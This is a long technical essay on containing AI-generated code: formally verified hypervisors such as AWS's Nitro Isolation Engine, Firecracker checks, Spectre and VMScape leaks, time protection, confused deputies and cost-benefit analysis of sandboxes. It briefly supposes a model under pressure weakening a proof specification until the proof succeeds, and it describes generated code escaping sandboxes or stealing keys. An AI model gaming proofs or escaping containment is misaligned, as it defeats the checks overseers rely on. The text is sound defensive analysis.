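AWS has brought a similar division into commercial use. Its EC2 service rents out virtual machines, and since 2017 the Nitro Hypervisor has isolated them from one another. The hypervisor also contains device drivers and AWS-specific features, which would have made it very hard to verify. In December 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a small new component that runs beneath the hypervisor on machines with Graviton5, AWS's latest Arm-based processor. AWS made these machines generally available in 2026, and customers can't switch the component off.

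Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the Isolation Engine as a separation kernel, a term Rushby introduced in 1981 for a minimal kernel that only keeps compartments apart. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine, how much memory to give it, when to run it and where to move it, but it no longer has the privilege to access a guest's data directly. It must send requests to the Isolation Engine, which checks each one before acting.

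The most important hardware the engine controls is the set of tables that translate guests' addresses into physical memory. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine also mediates all access to guests' processor registers and to input and output devices. If this is right, a flaw in the rest of the hypervisor shouldn't let an attacker read or change a customer's data unless the engine has a flaw too.

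### What AWS says it has proved

Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, group the results into three classes:

- Functional correctness means that the engine behaves as its specification requires. The proof also establishes that each verified operation finishes, uses memory safely and never stops with a runtime error.
- Confidentiality means that a guest's state stays hidden from an observer, apart from releases that the policy permits.
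- Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine don't affect another's private state.

AWS wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust and gave that subset a formal semantics in Isabelle/HOL. The subset leaves out features such as dynamic dispatch, where a program decides at run time which code a call will execute. Each operation has a contract that defines the states in which it may start and what must be true when it finishes. In one of Amazon Science's examples, the contract covers a request to turn on a virtual processor that is already on. The engine must return an error code and leave everything else unchanged. The second requirement matters most for isolation, because without it, code that returned the right error but also altered another guest's memory would satisfy the contract.

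The confidentiality proof uses a more abstract specification, in which each request to the engine is a single step, and connects it to the detailed contracts by refinement. AWS then proves Rushby's step consistency for these steps. A program that set a public register to 1 only if a private register held a certain value would violate step consistency, because an observer could learn something about the private register. One practical consequence of the proof, relevant to Lampson's leak 0, is that the engine always erases a guest's memory before another guest can use it.

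The SeKVM example shows why treating a request as a single step needs care when several processors share a table. AWS reports using two more verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove the locks and other coordination code correct. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also describes using Verus on key components of the engine. AWS has promised a fuller account of how it reasons about concurrent code.

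The Isabelle models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 by mid-2026. Their length indicates how much work the project took but not how strong the result is, since a long proof can establish a narrow property.

### What the Nitro proof doesn't cover

Chong and colleagues report that the proof of functional correctness covers the core requests for managing virtual machines, guests' power management, various utility requests and only a subset of the code for aborts, which are the faults a processor raises when, for example, it can't complete a memory access. Mulligan's announcement had described the coverage less precisely, as "all operations". AWS plans to extend the proof to the management of PCI devices, such as network and storage cards, and to the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers devices' signals to guests.

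Those gaps are substantial for a component meant to isolate guests. Many devices can read and write memory directly, so a mistake in assigning one could expose a guest's data even if every verified operation worked correctly. AWS still tests the unverified code, but a customer should read "mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation" as a claim about only the operations the proof covers.

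The Nitro proof also assumes, according to Saidi, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. It relies on a formal specification of the Graviton5 processor's architecture, and the team used code generated from its specifications to test the system's conformance. For side channels, AWS relies on design measures. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes limiting which critical resources customers share.

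The theorem doesn't guarantee availability either. Each verified operation finishes, but the Nitro Hypervisor, which is outside the proof, still controls which virtual machine runs and for how long.

### Outside assessment of the Nitro proof

Nearly everything known about the engine comes from AWS or people who worked on the project. AWS calls it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, and trade coverage such as Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* attributes that description to the company. SeKVM had a machine-checked security proof years earlier, so the engine could be first only among commercially deployed hypervisors.

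*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists four items under independent validation. Three are AWS's own documents or contract terms. The fourth is a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, which found no gaps in the Nitro System's design that would undermine AWS's claims. The review covered the interfaces AWS staff use to administer the system, and it came two years before the Isolation Engine.

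Other researchers have had some access to the project. AWS open-sourced its general tools for reasoning about Rust, and attendees of a 2026 tutorial at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, worked through examples from the project. The tutorial was useful for teaching the method, but it wasn't an audit. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

Checking the deductions would then be quick, since Isabelle checked a version of about a quarter of a million lines in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Reviewers would mainly have to judge whether the specification means what customers think it means, whether the processor model is accurate, and whether AWS deploys the code it verified. Until someone outside AWS has done this, the proof is strong evidence from a capable team with an interest in the result.

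### Bounded checks on Firecracker

AWS also uses automated reasoning on Firecracker, through a bounded model checker for Rust called Kani, but the result is much more limited. A developer writes a harness, which resembles a test except that an input can stand for every value of its type. Kani then searches for a case that violates a stated property, within set limits such as a maximum buffer size or number of loop iterations. Within those limits, this is far more thorough than testing, but it doesn't prove by induction that the property holds for every sequence of actions a guest might take.

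The Kani project (2022) chose to check Firecracker's simulated devices because a guest needs them to do useful work and Firecracker can't trust the guest. After a seven-month collaboration, the Kani project (2023) reported that Firecracker's developers were running 27 harnesses on every code change, which took about 15 minutes. The harnesses mainly checked the rate limiter, which restricts a guest's disk and network traffic, and the layer that carries data between the guest and the simulated devices.

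These checks are good engineering, and they keep working as the code changes. But 27 local properties don't prove that a guest can't escape. That proof would also have to cover KVM and the host's Linux kernel. Firecracker's 2026 memory-corruption advisory concerned a simulated device, the general kind of code the project had targeted. AWS also used Kani on the Isolation Engine, to supplement the Isabelle proof.

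### The cost of proofs

Li and colleagues compare the effort behind three verified systems, including CertiKOS, a research kernel. The last column shows the effort divided by the amount of code.

| System | Lines verified | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 9,000 | 10 | 1.1 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 3 | 0.5 |
| SeKVM's core | 3,800 | 2 | 0.5 |

The projects proved different properties with different tools, so the comparison is rough. Even at the lower rate, verifying all two million lines of KVM and Linux would take about a thousand person-years, and developers would change much of the code before the proof was finished. This is why both SeKVM and AWS isolated a small core first.

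Newer tools automate more of the work. With Verus, a programmer writes specifications and proof hints in Rust, and a solver fills in many of the steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used Verus to prove the functional correctness of Atmosphere, a microkernel with 6,000 lines of executable code, and argue that such tools make it practical to verify more complex systems. In *VeriSMo*, Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) verified a security module for confidential virtual machines, which the processor encrypts to protect them from their own hypervisor. A 32-core machine checks the whole proof in about six minutes, so developers can rerun the check after each change.

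Language models could further reduce the work of writing proofs, because a proof assistant checks every proof regardless of who wrote it. Only a small part of Isabelle's code can create a theorem, so Isabelle rejects an invalid proof whether it comes from a model or a person. But there is still little public evidence that models have reduced the effort of a kernel or hypervisor proof. Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust* describes researchers as "exploring" language models to ease the writing of Verus proofs, which is a research aim, not a measured saving. AWS's team attributes its savings in effort to Isabelle's built-in automation and to proof searches the team programmed itself.

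Even if proofs took less work, people would still have to decide what to prove. While verifying their module, Zhou and colleagues found a subtle confidentiality requirement that the developers of AMD's corresponding module had overlooked. A model can't be relied on to notice a missing requirement, and one under pressure to finish a proof could weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, and the proof assistant would accept the result.

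### Two virtual machines for the example server

How much a verified hypervisor helps the example server depends on where the operator puts the key. If the operator rents one Graviton5 virtual machine and runs both the server and the generated functions inside it, the Isolation Engine protects that machine from other customers, but its proof doesn't cover whether a function can read the key. The function and the server are in the same guest, so only the guest's kernel and the other layers inside it keep them apart.

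If the operator moves the function and its interpreter to a second virtual machine, then, within the proof's coverage and assumptions, the function can't read or alter the server's memory even if it takes over its guest kernel. SeKVM would need the same arrangement, because a server running directly on the host Linux kernel would be in the part of the system that the proof treats as hostile.

The operator also has to choose a boundary that the proof covers. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes an AWS product that gives each container workload its own Firecracker microVM and kernel. Before relying on the Isabelle proof, a customer would need to confirm that the machine has the Isolation Engine and that the boundary around each microVM is enforced by the engine, not just by Firecracker and an ordinary host kernel.

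The theorem doesn't limit what code can do inside the second virtual machine, so the test harness has to stay outside it, as with LFI and WebAssembly. If the operator copies the API key into that machine, the function can read it, even though the hypervisor protects the key from every other virtual machine.

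## What can still go wrong when the proof is correct?

Suppose the operator of the example server keeps the API key in one virtual machine and runs the generated functions in another, on a hypervisor with a correct proof of isolation. A function might still obtain secrets through hardware behaviour that the proof's model leaves out, or exploit a bug in the unverified code that passes data between the machines. It might also use up a resource the server needs, or do damage with permissions the operator deliberately gave it.

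### Secrets in discarded work

The processor model in a proof usually describes what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes. Manufacturers leave timing unspecified so that they can redesign a chip without breaking existing programs.

Modern processors get much of their speed from **speculative execution**. When a program has to choose between two paths and the value that decides the choice hasn't arrived from memory, the processor predicts the path from past behaviour and starts running it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path. Afterwards, the registers and memory contain exactly what they would have contained without the prediction.

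However, the cache still holds the data that the discarded instructions fetched, as *SoK* (2021) explains, and reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that this difference can leak secrets. Suppose trusted code checks that a position lies inside an array before reading from it. If the position is outside, the check correctly fails, but a processor that predicted it would succeed may already have read a secret stored beyond the array and used it to choose what to fetch next. The processor discards the secret, but an attacker can time later reads to work out what was fetched, and from that infer the secret.

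A program can leak a secret through timing without breaking the rules of the instruction set. Two runs with different secrets can end with the same registers and memory and differ only in how long they take, so a noninterference proof doesn't rule out the leak if its model leaves out time.

*Spectre Attacks* describes a program that read the whole memory of a victim program, and a JavaScript version that defeated the browser's sandbox. On the example server, a function inside the server's process might obtain the key this way even if it had no reference to the key and every check worked. A separate process is safer, but the processor may not fully isolate processes from each other. Tests in *Reverse Engineering the Apple M1 Conditional Branch Predictor for Out-of-Place Spectre Mistraining* (2025) showed that neither type of core in the M1 isolates conditional branch predictions between processes.

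Virtual machines have leaked data too. In September 2025, four researchers at ETH Zurich published an attack called VMScape. Openwall (2025) quotes their finding that the branch predictor in every AMD Zen processor, including the latest, can't distinguish the host's code from a guest's. A hostile guest could therefore influence predictions in QEMU, an ordinary host process that simulates devices for virtual machines. According to the abstract reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering (2025), the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on a Zen 4 machine and exposed disk encryption keys. At that rate, an attacker who knows where a 256-bit key is stored could read it in one second, though reading a gigabyte would take about a year.

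The demonstration read the memory of the host process, so on the example server it would threaten any disk key or password that process holds. Ubuntu's *VMSCAPE* (2025) describes the flaw as affecting hypervisors that use KVM on certain AMD, Hygon and Intel processors, with QEMU as one example. Firecracker also combines KVM with an ordinary host process, so its operators should check for the fix too.

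Linux now clears the branch predictor after a guest gives up control and before the host process resumes. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* notes that this slows workloads most when they switch between the two often. Linux's existing protections against an earlier form of Spectre covered the kernel but not the host process. Researchers also test processors for such leaks, as in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), but tests can't rule out further leaks.

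### Time protection

*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) proposes a more general remedy, which was built into an experimental version of seL4. The operating system would control what programs can learn from timing, just as it controls which memory they can reach. If the speed of any hardware depends on past use, the operating system must either divide that hardware between programs or reset it when the processor switches programs.

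The kernel can divide the larger caches outside a processor core by giving each program memory that maps to a different part of the cache. It can't divide the small caches and branch predictors inside a core this way, so it has to reset them each time it switches programs. The reset may take longer if the previous program changed more of their contents, which would reveal information about that program to the next one. The kernel therefore makes every switch take as long as the slowest possible one.

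Ordinary processors can't always reset the internal state that creates timing channels. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, recounts that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested had no way to reset some of this state, so some channels could not be closed. Researchers have since added an instruction to open-source RISC-V processors that resets it. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, report that a version for a more complex, high-performance core closed its timing channels and reduced performance by 1.0 per cent.

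The seL4 researchers also want to prove that time protection works. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges that seL4's original verification "has no concept of time". Adding exact timings would require details that manufacturers don't publish, and the resulting model would be too complicated to reason about.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, avoid this by tracking places instead of times. For each program u, let touched(u) be every address that might be accessed while u is running, including by the kernel on its behalf, and let partition(u) be the addresses set aside for u. The main condition is

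touched(u) ⊆ partition(u) for every program u.

The set may include unused addresses, as long as it stays inside the partition. If the condition holds, u's accesses can't disturb another program's part of the outer caches, whatever their order. Resetting the core and waiting for a fixed time deal with the rest.

The theorem guarantees that one program's secrets can't affect another's timing if the kernel satisfies the condition and the hardware resets and divides its state as required. Buckley and colleagues also assumed a single processor core running one thread at a time, and programs that never communicate.

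Even the unfinished proof has been useful. Ge's design loaded some shared kernel data into the cache before each switch to make the cache's state predictable. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary memory accesses cannot do this reliably unless the cache's exact rule for removing data is known. They also tested giving each program its own copy of the kernel. When programs shared a copy, each signal carried about a hundredth of a bit, so leaking a 256-bit key would take about 27,000 signals. With separate copies, they could not distinguish any leak from statistical noise.

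In the September talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reports that the time protection proof for seL4's abstract specification is still in progress, and that the proof for the C code depends on it. The original plan caused more than 685 breakages in existing proofs, so the team changed its approach.

Complete isolation also wouldn't suit the example server, which has to read the function's answer. If the server and the function share memory for this, the server's read changes the cache, and the function can detect the change. Copying the answer between separate areas of memory closes this channel, but Sison puts the overhead at roughly 19 to 34 per cent per page of memory. For now, an operator with valuable secrets can run the functions on a separate physical machine that holds none of those secrets. The functions then share no cache or branch predictor with the machine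 where the secrets are kept.

### Bugs around verified code

A proof can also describe the hardware accurately and still leave out important software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs across IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs.

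| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi could treat one client request as several commands |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's didn't require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

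Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't check for them in data from clients. The example server could have the same bug if it stored test results one per line and copied each function's answer into the record unchanged. An answer containing a line break could then add a false result, even if the hypervisor kept the two machines apart as its theorem requires.

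The specification bug in IronFleet was harder to see because the code correctly recognised repeated requests and ignored them. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, since their definition of correctness didn't include the feature. Users who expected the feature still couldn't rely on the proof to guarantee it.

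Secrecy is especially easy to lose this way. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator whose specification allows it to return any integer. Code that returns a secret integer satisfies this specification. seL4's developers avoided the problem in their confidentiality proof by leaving no such choices in the specification's visible behaviour. Another gap remains between that specification and seL4's English manual. Sison reports that nobody has yet proved everything a developer would expect from the manual's descriptions of system calls.

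The most alarming of the 16 bugs was in IronFleet's build tool. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, the tool could report success for any code, including code that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues recommend routinely testing verification tools on programs that should fail verification, and breaking correct code on purpose to check whether the proof fails. On the example server, a developer could remove the hypervisor's step that erases memory before reuse and rerun the proof. If it still succeeded, the specification would be missing a requirement.

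The study's own testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Verifying more of the code also helps. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code. The study covered only three research prototypes, none of them a sandbox, so its numbers don't predict how many bugs surround a verified hypervisor. But the faulty code was mostly in interfaces of a few hundred lines, which suggests where to look.

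### Using up the machine

Most isolation theorems don't guarantee that any program on the machine will keep running. A function can stay inside its virtual machine and still use so much memory, processor time or disk space that the server can't respond to customers.

The usual protection is a **quota**, a fixed limit on how much of a resource one program can use. The example server already limits each function to 256 megabytes and five seconds, but the limits must also work together. Let n be the number of functions running at once, q the memory quota for each, r the memory reserved for the server and C the machine's total. The operator needs

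n × q + r ≤ C.

With 16 gigabytes in total and four reserved for the server, the machine can safely run 48 functions at once. If the operator allows 100, they can together try to use 25 gigabytes without any function exceeding its quota. Most programs use much less than their quota, so operators are often tempted to allow more than 48. That works for ordinary programs, but an attacker can make every function use its full quota at the same time.

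Limits per function also don't stop one customer from filling the queue. If a customer submits 1,000 endless loops and the server runs 48 at a time for five seconds each, the next customer waits 100 seconds. A limit of eight running functions per customer would leave 40 slots for everyone else. An attacker could get around this by opening many accounts, so the limit has to apply to something expensive to duplicate, such as a paid account.

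Quotas should cover disk space, the number of processes and files, network traffic and the length of the output. They also have to count work that trusted programs do for the function. Three of the bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study concerned resource limits. In one, a Verdi server that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to return to service, and the leading server ran out of stack memory while preparing the list of missed requests. The code that crashed came from verified source, but the proof didn't cover stack use.

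The example server could fail in a similar way when it reads an answer. The function might build a deeply nested list within its 256-megabyte quota, and the server might then run out of stack memory while converting it. The function's quota doesn't apply to this conversion, so the server should check the answer's length and depth first.

A proof can include quotas. "No function ever holds more than 256 megabytes" is an invariant like the others. Fixed allocations also remove the kind of channel that Gligor found in a shared memory allocator, but they leave reserved memory idle when nobody needs it. Proving that customers get an answer within ten seconds is harder, because it requires limits on the number of requests, a scheduler that gives every program its turn, and a reliable maximum for the time each step takes.

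A server running on seL4 may still miss a deadline, even though Buckley and colleagues list availability among the properties that the kernel has been proved able to enforce. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes work to re-establish the longest time that the kernel itself can take. Some of the necessary limits on loops and instruction times are still being worked out.

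### Permitted services that do too much

The Java exploits discussed earlier often relied on a confused deputy, a trusted program that misuses its privileges for somebody else. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that any customer could use. The company gave it permission to write files in a protected directory so that it could record statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked the request and correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write to that file.

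Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A customer would pass the compiler a capability to the output file instead of the file's name, and could pass one for the billing file only if the customer already had it.

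Spectre fits the same pattern. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) calls the mispredicted instructions a confused deputy because they read memory that the victim program is allowed to read but the attacker is not.

Even when a proof correctly shows that a program obeys its sandbox's policy, the program can leak data through a service the policy lets it contact. Suppose the generated functions sometimes need reference data, so the operator lets them contact only one internal service, which fetches web pages. A proof shows that they never contact anything else. But if the service fetches any address it receives, a function can include confidential records in its request, and the service will send them to an outside website.

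Lampson's transitivity rule would have prevented this, because it lets a confined program call an untrusted service only if the service is confined too. The package server in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a related case, but the agents there needed a flaw in the software, whereas a confused deputy can cause the same harm while working as its developers intended.

An operator therefore has to count everything a permitted service will do on request as part of the function's own authority. The operator could limit the web service to a fixed list of pages that the function selects by number, so that the function cannot put data in an address. The choice and timing of each request could still leak a few bits. For the paid service, a wrapper outside the sandbox, like the one described earlier, can add the key so that the function never needs it. The function can still waste the calls that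 the wrapper permits, and the operator has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's post, predicts that AI agents will create many more confused deputies and recommends capabilities. Capabilities solve Hardy's problem, in which a user names something that only the deputy may access, but they don't help when the operator has granted too much authority.

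### Outputs that other programs trust

A function can also cause harm after it finishes running. Confinement covers only what the function does inside the sandbox, and the function's output may later affect unconfined programs.

In the clearest case, a function passes all its tests on the example server, which then installs it in a product and runs it with ordinary privileges and none of the protections used during testing. The function could behave well on the test inputs and read the key later. Files carry the same risk, as in Commey's attacks that left a file for the developer's other tools to run.

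Even an answer that contains no code can cause harm when another program uses it. A wrong number might set the dose in a medical report or the price on a website. A paragraph might go to another language model, which could treat a sentence in it as an instruction. If that model can send email or change files, it becomes a confused deputy too.

The receiving program should therefore check what the answer contains, as well as convert it safely. If a function should return an average, the receiving program can accept only a single number between the smallest and largest inputs. This prevents the answer from carrying code or instructions, but the average can still be wrong. If the output has to be a program, the operator can keep it sandboxed in the finished product, or have a person review it before it gets wider access.

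A noninterference theorem can't remove the risk that the generated code's answer leads to harm, because the policy has to let the answer influence something. Once the answer is released, safety depends on what people and programs do with it.

### Whether the proof was worth having

One could argue that proofs of confinement are pointless because there are so many ways to cause harm without contradicting a theorem. An attacker has no reason to attack the verified part when the connecting code or a permitted service is easier. A proof also takes a great deal of work, and people may stop looking for problems once a system is called "verified".

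But unproved sandboxes share all these weaknesses. Spectre affects programs on ordinary Linux as much as programs on seL4, and a poorly secured web service leaks records to code in any sandbox that can contact it. An unproved sandbox may also have flaws in its boundary. On the example server, a proof of the hypervisor would rule out escapes through errors in the verified operations, whatever function a model writes and however capable the model becomes.

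Fonseca and colleagues' results support this view. They looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols and found none, whereas one year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol errors. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems had more features and far more users. Their explanation is still convincing. A verified component can violate a property covered by the proof only if its developers make matching mistakes in the code and in the specification or tools.

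The other benefit is a written list of assumptions. The seL4 Foundation says that its isolation proof for 64-bit Arm holds "under the assumptions listed here". For the example server, such a list would include the processor and its fixes, the exact version of the hypervisor, the contents of the second virtual machine and the behaviour of the code that reads the answers. An operator can test each item and retest it after an update. An ordinary stack of layers relies on similar assumptions, but usually nobody has written them down.

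A list of what a proof doesn't cover can be incomplete, as Lampson feared about his own list of channels, but it can still help people guard against dangers that nobody has discovered yet. seL4's information-flow proofs of 2013 didn't cover timing channels. When Spectre appeared about five years later, anyone who had read what the proofs covered would already have known not to rely on them to prevent timing leaks.

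However, the objection is right about priorities. Moving the key out of the function's reach takes an afternoon, and until the operator does that, a verified hypervisor does not stop the function from reading it.

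## When is it reasonable to run generated code without a proof?

Most operators who run generated code have no proof that their sandbox will contain it and won't get one soon, so they have to decide how much unproved protection is enough. People who build and study these systems disagree, partly because they make different assumptions about who or what wrote the code.

### Three positions

The least demanding position is that checks inside the language runtime are enough for code that is merely faulty. Saveliev and colleagues take a careful version of this position, offering SeqMaestro's syntax check only as protection against accidental or casual misuse. Their reasoning is sound for mistakes, because mistakes aren't deliberate attempts to escape the sandbox. But it depends on knowing who wrote the code, and hostile text in the input can in effect change the author without the operator noticing.

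The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, also considers accidents the more pressing problem. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* names agents accidentally damaging infrastructure as the primary current concern. Even so, the simplest of the sandboxing tools that the institute released in August 2025 uses containers, and the institute provides virtual machines for high-risk tests.

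NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, argues for the second position, that potentially hostile code needs at least a separate kernel or virtual machine. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the team published in January 2026, points out that an application can inspect a command before it runs but can't monitor what happens once the command starts another process. Operating-system controls cover those processes too. But if the sandbox shares the host's kernel, hostile code can attack the kernel directly, so the team recommends a virtual machine or something similar. It thinks gVisor is better than a shared kernel but may be weaker than full virtualisation.

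The team recommends the virtual machine but does not require it. The controls it does require restrict network connections, block writing outside the agent's working directory, and block changes to configuration files, which other programs may later run without a sandbox.

The third position is that high-stakes uses need a proof. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made the general case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want an AI system to come with a mathematical model of how it affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof applies only to the model, and that the physical world is too complex to model and measure accurately enough for strong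 guarantees.

Dickson's objection is weaker against a proof about a sandbox, because people designed the computer and documented its instructions, though Spectre shows that the objection still has some force. It is much stronger if the specification also has to cover what happens after a function's answer reaches a hospital or a power grid. It is therefore realistic to demand a proof of confinement for a high-stakes use, but that proof can't show that the whole use is safe.

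### Expected loss

An operator can compare precautions by estimating what each one saves. Let N be the number of runs in a year, p the chance that a run escapes, and D the damage from one escape. Then

expected loss = N × p × D.

Suppose the example server runs a million functions a year, and that moving them into virtual machines adds 100 milliseconds to each run, in line with the rough startup figures given earlier. That adds 100,000 seconds a year, or about 28 machine-hours, which would cost about $14 at 50 cents an hour. Suppose also that each stolen API key costs $10,000 in fraudulent calls and cleanup, and that the operator replaces the key after each theft. The hourly price and the cost of a theft are assumptions that an operator should replace with real figures.

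The virtual machines then pay for their startup time if they reduce p by more than

14 / (1,000,000 × 10,000) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹,

which is about one escape in 700 million runs. By the rule of three, the operator would need about two billion clean runs to show that the existing sandbox is already that safe. At a million a year, this would take two thousand years. So startup time is a poor reason for rejecting a virtual machine in this case.

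Setting up the sandbox is the larger cost. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* says that running generated Python in a Firecracker microVM is more robust than filtering it, but takes substantial resources and engineering work. A week of an engineer's time might cost $4,000, so the $14 is negligible by comparison.

Whether $4,000 is worth spending depends on p, which nobody knows well. This table shows the expected yearly loss from a million runs for p between one in a billion and one in a million.

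| Damage from one escape | Loss if p is one in a billion | Loss if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | $100 |
| $10,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

For the $100 key, the work isn't worth it anywhere in the range. For the other two, the decision can go either way in the first year. An operator with no idea where p lies shouldn't simply take the middle of the range, because the high values contribute most of the expected loss. If p is as likely to lie in one factor of ten as in another, its average is

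(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁹) / ln 1000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷,

more than four times the middle value on that scale. The expected loss is then about $1,400 a year for the $10,000 key. If the virtual machine removed nearly all of that risk, it would pay for itself in about three years. With a million dollars at stake, it would take less than two weeks.

This calculation works for a model that makes mistakes, since its bad programs turn up more or less at random, but it works poorly for an adversary, because an escape that works once usually works every time. For an adversary, the operator should replace N × p with the chance that somebody finds and uses an escape during the year, and include in D everything the attacker takes before anyone notices. If that chance is 5 per cent and D is $10,000, the expected loss is $500 for the year. The number of runs then hardly matters. A server that runs a hundred functions a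 year may be as exposed as one that runs a million if the same hostile text reaches both.

Few operators could justify commissioning a proof on these numbers. SeKVM's verified core took two person-years, or $400,000 at an assumed $200,000 each, far more than a $10,000 key is worth at any p in the table. But an operator can rent a machine with a partly verified hypervisor from AWS, which has already paid for the proof and spread its cost over many customers. The operator then only needs to consider whether the verified product costs more than the alternative or does the job less well.

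Expected loss is also the wrong guide when a single escape would be unbearable. A company that would go bankrupt after one leak can't average its losses over twenty years. The best argument for the third position is that a rare failure matters more for such a company than its average cost suggests.

### Reducing the damage

An operator who can't estimate the probability of a sandbox escape can still limit the damage it would cause. Reducing the loss from a stolen key from $10,000 to $100 cuts the expected loss by a factor of 100, whatever the probability of an escape. Adding another sandbox layer might reduce that probability by as much, or hardly at all if the new layer shares a weakness with the existing ones.

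The first step is to keep secrets out of the sandbox. NVIDIA's red team advises starting with no credentials and adding only what the task needs, preferably through a broker that issues short-lived tokens. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests a proxy that adds the credential to a request after it leaves the sandbox, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The functions on the example server need credentials only if their task is to call the paid service.

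Removing the network connection protects any confidential data that has to remain, such as the test inputs. If some access is necessary, NVIDIA recommends allowing only a narrow list of destinations and limiting name lookups, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. The NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work. This setup would suit the example server, whose libraries rarely change.

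A disposable machine limits what a function can read from earlier functions or leave behind for later ones. NVIDIA's red team describes destroying the sandbox after every task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly. Weekly rebuilding may be good enough for one developer on one project, but on the example server about 19,000 functions would share a machine between rebuilds, and the first hostile one could tamper with all the rest.

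The code should return only the kind of output the task needs, and the server should check that output. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for typed interfaces, which fix the kind of data that may pass, and robust checks on inputs and outputs. In NVIDIA's WebAssembly example, the code has to produce a chart. A wrapper converts the chart to JSON, a text format for data, and any other output causes an error. A chart can still be misleading, but it is much easier to check than a program or a page of text.

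That example also moves execution to the user's device. The server sends a web page containing the generated code and Pyodide, and the code runs inside the user's browser. Malicious code run this way has no access to the server's files or to other users' data. The browser's sandbox protects the user's device.

Running the code in the user's browser shifts the risk to the user. If a stranger's hostile text steered the model, the code may reach whatever the page can reach, including data from the user's session. The operator should therefore serve the code from a separate web address where the user isn't logged in. The method also doesn't suit the example server's tests, because a user who controls the device could read the expected answers or report that every test passed. It works best when only the user depends on the result, as with a chart of the user's own data.

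Damage also depends on how long an escape lasts. The NCSC says operators should be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the process. It suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are there to watch.

### Attempts to grade sandboxes

An operator choosing a product would like a grade that reflects p, but the existing schemes grade the type of protection. The UK AI Security Institute's guide to choosing a sandbox grades isolation on three separate scales: which tools the model may use, how well the host is protected, and what the model can reach over the network. Separate scales are useful because a strong virtual machine with an open network would score well on host protection and badly on network access.

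*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, released in March 2026 by a developer who publishes as georgebuilds, presents a more detailed scheme. It divides protection into seven layers, from isolation of the running code to logging, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. At strength 1 a program can ignore the protection, at 3 the kernel enforces it, and at 4 the thing an attacker would need is supposed to be absent. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can adjust the rules.

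TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes how the scheme uses these scores. It counts a product as addressing data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all have a strength of at least 2. These are the published strengths for three products and one combination:

| Product | Files | Network | Credentials | Meets the rule on data theft |
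|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4 | 2 | 1 | No |
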